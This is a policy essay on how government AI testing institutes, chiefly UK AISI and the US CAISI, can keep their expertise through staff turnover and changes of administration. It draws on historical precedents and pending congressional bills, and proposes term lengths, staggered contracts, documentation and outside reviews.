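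In April 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that none of the country's few atomic bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that used to assemble them had broken up, and the military had not finished training replacements.

Los Alamos recovered because it got a legal owner, a steady budget and a clear job. The commission took it over in January 1947 and paid for permanent housing. Bradbury planned tests of improved bombs, held in 1948, and brought back wartime scientists such as Hans Bethe as consultants. He remained director until 1970.

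Bletchley Park kept more of its expertise because it had grown out of a permanent organisation. The Government Code and Cypher School had existed since 1919, and after the war it continued as a smaller organisation, renamed GCHQ. Turing left, but Hugh Alexander, who had worked with him on German naval messages, joined GCHQ in 1946 and later ran its codebreaking for two decades.

### Three recent endings

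Britain's Vaccine Taskforce stopped being a separate body in October 2022, when the government split its work between the UK Health Security Agency and the Office for Life Sciences. Kate Bingham, its first chair, and Clive Dix, her successor, publicly complained that the government was letting its expertise go. They were defending a body they had helped build, and by then there was a reasonable case for moving vaccine buying into a permanent agency. But the taskforce had brought in people from industry to judge unproven vaccines, and an official who can manage a contract for a proven vaccine can't necessarily do that.

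The US Digital Service survived as an organisation but lost its purpose. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service by executive order and made it the base for Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive. About 40 of its staff lost their jobs in February. Another 21 resigned together later that month, writing that they would not use their skills to dismantle public services.

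18F, a team of software specialists inside the General Services Administration, lasted a few weeks longer. It had opened in 2014 and built websites and software for other agencies for a fee. The administration dismissed its staff of about 90 overnight on 1 March 2025, calling their work non-critical.

No law had established any of these bodies, so ministers or officials could end them without a vote. Money gave little protection, even though Congress had awarded the Digital Service $200 million in 2021 to spend over several years and 18F earned its own income. The Digital Service's place in the White House had given its engineers access across the government, but it also made the service more useful to a new president with other plans. An AI testing body close to the president runs the same risk, especially if it holds companies' secrets and unreleased models.

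### Who is leaving the AI institutes?

The American testing centre has had trouble keeping a leader. Chris Fall, who replaced Collin Burns in April 2026, left after about three months. His stand-in, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had headed NIST for only three weeks, according to Axios. In November ABC News reported that the centre had lost other staff, but did not say how many.

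The British institute has changed leaders as well, but in a more orderly way. Oliver Ilott, its founding director, became interim head of AI policy at its parent ministry in August 2025. His new responsibilities include the institute, according to his government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ to replace him and said he wanted to make the institute a "lasting authority", according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ about a year later. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

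UK AISI is also losing its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, though he will stay on as an adviser. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, has split her time between the institute and Downing Street since August 2025, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025).

The institute has had three directors in three years, which is a lot for a scientific body. But Ilott, Beaumont and Leung took their expertise to other parts of the British state, where the institute can still consult them. The departures from the American centre look more like an outright loss of expertise.

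Leadership changes are weak evidence of how long the engineers who run the tests stay, and neither institute publishes figures on this. The 24-month contracts that UK AISI gave 15 senior or highly paid recruits between April and September 2025 will run out between April and September 2027. If the institute wants to keep these people, it should settle their future employment well before then.

### The bills in Congress

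Obernolte, a California Republican, has argued since at least January 2026 for a law to preserve the centre. He said at a hearing that it had much the same functions under Biden and Trump, and that it would be unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". MeriTalk reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed on the need for a law but wanted the centre to concentrate on technical standards. A law could therefore preserve the centre but let its testing decline, unless it required testing.

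Obernolte's bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), does that. He introduced it in the House on 18 June with co-sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the director to evaluate American models and those of foreign adversaries. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and choose whether to publish, but would have no regulatory power. The centre would get its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

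The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 a week after it was introduced. It expanded the centre's duties, which now include tracking AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves, but did not change the funding. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the funding from $20 million to $100 million a year and another to lift a limit on specially hired experts, then withdrew both. He admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

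Obernolte has also drafted a much larger bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would treat the centre more generously.

| | House bill | Obernolte and Trahan's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised funding | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, with no deadline for spending it |
| Other income | None | Fees from large AI developers and licensed auditors |
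| Experts hired outside normal pay rules | At most 15 | No limit |
| Main addition to the centre's work | Assessing foreign and American progress | Licensing the auditors of AI companies and reviewing their reports |
| Expiry | 5 years after enactment | 3 years after enactment |

In July Obernolte repeated that the centre would need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress's estimate for a full-sized centre is similar, at $84 million. At the cost per person in the institute's model, $20 million would pay for about 44 people and $100 million for about 219. But under the draft, the $100 million would also have to cover the auditing scheme. Congress would still have to approve the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending, and it gave the centre the same $10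 million three years in a row.

Both texts would let the commerce secretary pay experts a basic salary as high as the vice president's, which is $292,300 in 2026. Senior scientists can now earn at most $228,000 before bonuses. Raising the House bill's 15 people from the current maximum to the new one would cost less than $1 million a year.

Neither text gives the director a fixed term or limits the reasons for dismissal, which weakens the legal protection. The expiry dates also fit poorly with multi-year appointments. If the draft became law in early 2027, it would lapse in early 2030, before a researcher hired in 2028 for four years had finished. The commerce secretary could keep the centre open without a law, as happens today, but the special salaries and the duty to test would end.

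The bills also have to pass. The House bill still needs votes in the full House and in the Senate, where Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have their own proposal, *S. 3952* (2026). An earlier version got through committee in 2024. Its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but failed after a few Republicans objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). One of those Republicans, Ted Cruz, now chairs the committee that has the new version.

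Even a law that establishes a body can be repealed. In September 2026, drafts of the next defence bill would have repealed the laws that established the Space Development Agency, a Pentagon body that buys satellites (Vincent, 2026, *SDA hopes to keep certain decision-making authorities as Congress weighs its future*). But a founding law still forces people who want to close a body to argue for it in public and win a vote, which would have made it harder to close 18F overnight.

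### Keeping the knowledge when people leave

A law keeps the organisation in place, but its staff will still come and go. Kratsios told the July hearing that the centre should attract talented people for "tours of duty". Temporary service is realistic given what the government pays, but how much the turnover harms the centre depends heavily on how long the tours last.

If a centre has 100 technical posts and everyone serves two years with staggered start dates, 50 people leave each year and the average tester has one year's experience. With four-year terms, 25 leave each year and average experience doubles. Each post costs about $456,000 a year, so having every newcomer work beside the person they replace for three months would cost $5.7 million a year with two-year terms and about $2.9 million with four-year terms. The centre could not staff such a scheme on its present budget, but a centre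 with $100 million could do so comfortably.

When contracts start matters as much as how long they last. A body that recruits most of its team in one urgent summer on identical contracts will lose those people all at once, perhaps when an important model needs testing. It can avoid this by giving some of the first recruits two-year terms and others three or four. Under the House bill, the American centre could also exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries, so a British engineer could fill a gap in Washington for a few months.

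A team loses less when someone leaves if it has written down its methods and shared its software. UK AISI's testing platform, Inspect, will keep working after the people who wrote it have left, and its many outside users can help maintain it. Much of 18F's code and many of its guides are still in use for the same reason.

But documents often leave out what their authors took for granted. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume making Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads. The government had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the trouble had helped delay the refurbished warhead by a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. Engineers at Los Alamos later explained that the original recipe had depended on an impurity that nobody at the time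 knew was important, so even thorough records might have left it out.

The result of an AI test can depend on details nobody has noticed, such as a line in the scaffolding that stops a model from giving up. A testing body can find some of these by having a new recruit repeat an old test using only the written instructions, while the test's designer still works there. If the scores differ, the two can look for the cause and add any missing details to the instructions.

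Training existing civil servants takes longer but produces people who are more likely to stay. The US Digital Service helped to design a course that taught federal contracting officers how to buy software, and its graduates work in many agencies that DOGE's arrival did not affect. A similar course could teach officials in defence, health and finance ministries to read an evaluation and spot a weak one. Few of them will ever build a cyber range, but after six months with a testing team, some could run the team's security, negotiate access to models or brief ministers, which is work that keeps a testing body running when its researchers change.

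### Is a permanent body a good idea?

Bush had serious reasons for closing OSRD. Scientists had accepted secrecy and direction because of the war, and he wanted them to be free to choose their own problems again. Universities also needed their teachers back. *Science, the Endless Frontier* estimated that the country had about 150,000 fewer graduates in science and technology because of the war.

His example suggests a broader case for temporary bodies. People who know they have two years tend to hurry, and recruits fresh from a company know recent methods that a long-serving official has only read about. A permanent body can also come to serve the industry it checks. The Minerals Management Service both collected oil companies' payments and policed their offshore safety. In 2008, when the agency was 26 years old, its department's inspector general reported that staff in one office had taken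 gifts from those companies. The government broke the agency up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Obernolte and Trahan's draft poses a milder version of this risk, since a centre funded partly by developers' fees may be reluctant to upset them.

But short terms don't prevent capture and can make it worse, because a tester who will need a job in 18 months has more reason to please a future employer than one with a secure career. Although OSRD closed, Bush wanted a permanent civilian organisation to follow it. The case for permanence is stronger for AI, because the war had ended but companies will keep releasing models. If UK AISI closed after a quiet year, its successor would have to build cyber ranges from scratch before the next model like Mythos.

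DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has existed since 1958, but the programme managers who choose its projects usually stay for three to five years. It pays others to do its research, so it loses less when a manager leaves than a laboratory does when its best engineer leaves. A testing body should therefore hire most of its researchers for similar fixed terms, but give long-term posts to the people who maintain its test systems, security and archive of transcripts.

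Congress could guard against the centre's decline by replacing the expiry date in its bills with a compulsory outside review every five years. Reviewers could give the centre a few models with hidden faults known only to them, and count how many of the faults its staff find. If staff did poorly, Congress would have a reason to replace the centre's leadership. A new administration that wanted to close the centre would find a good result hard to ignore.
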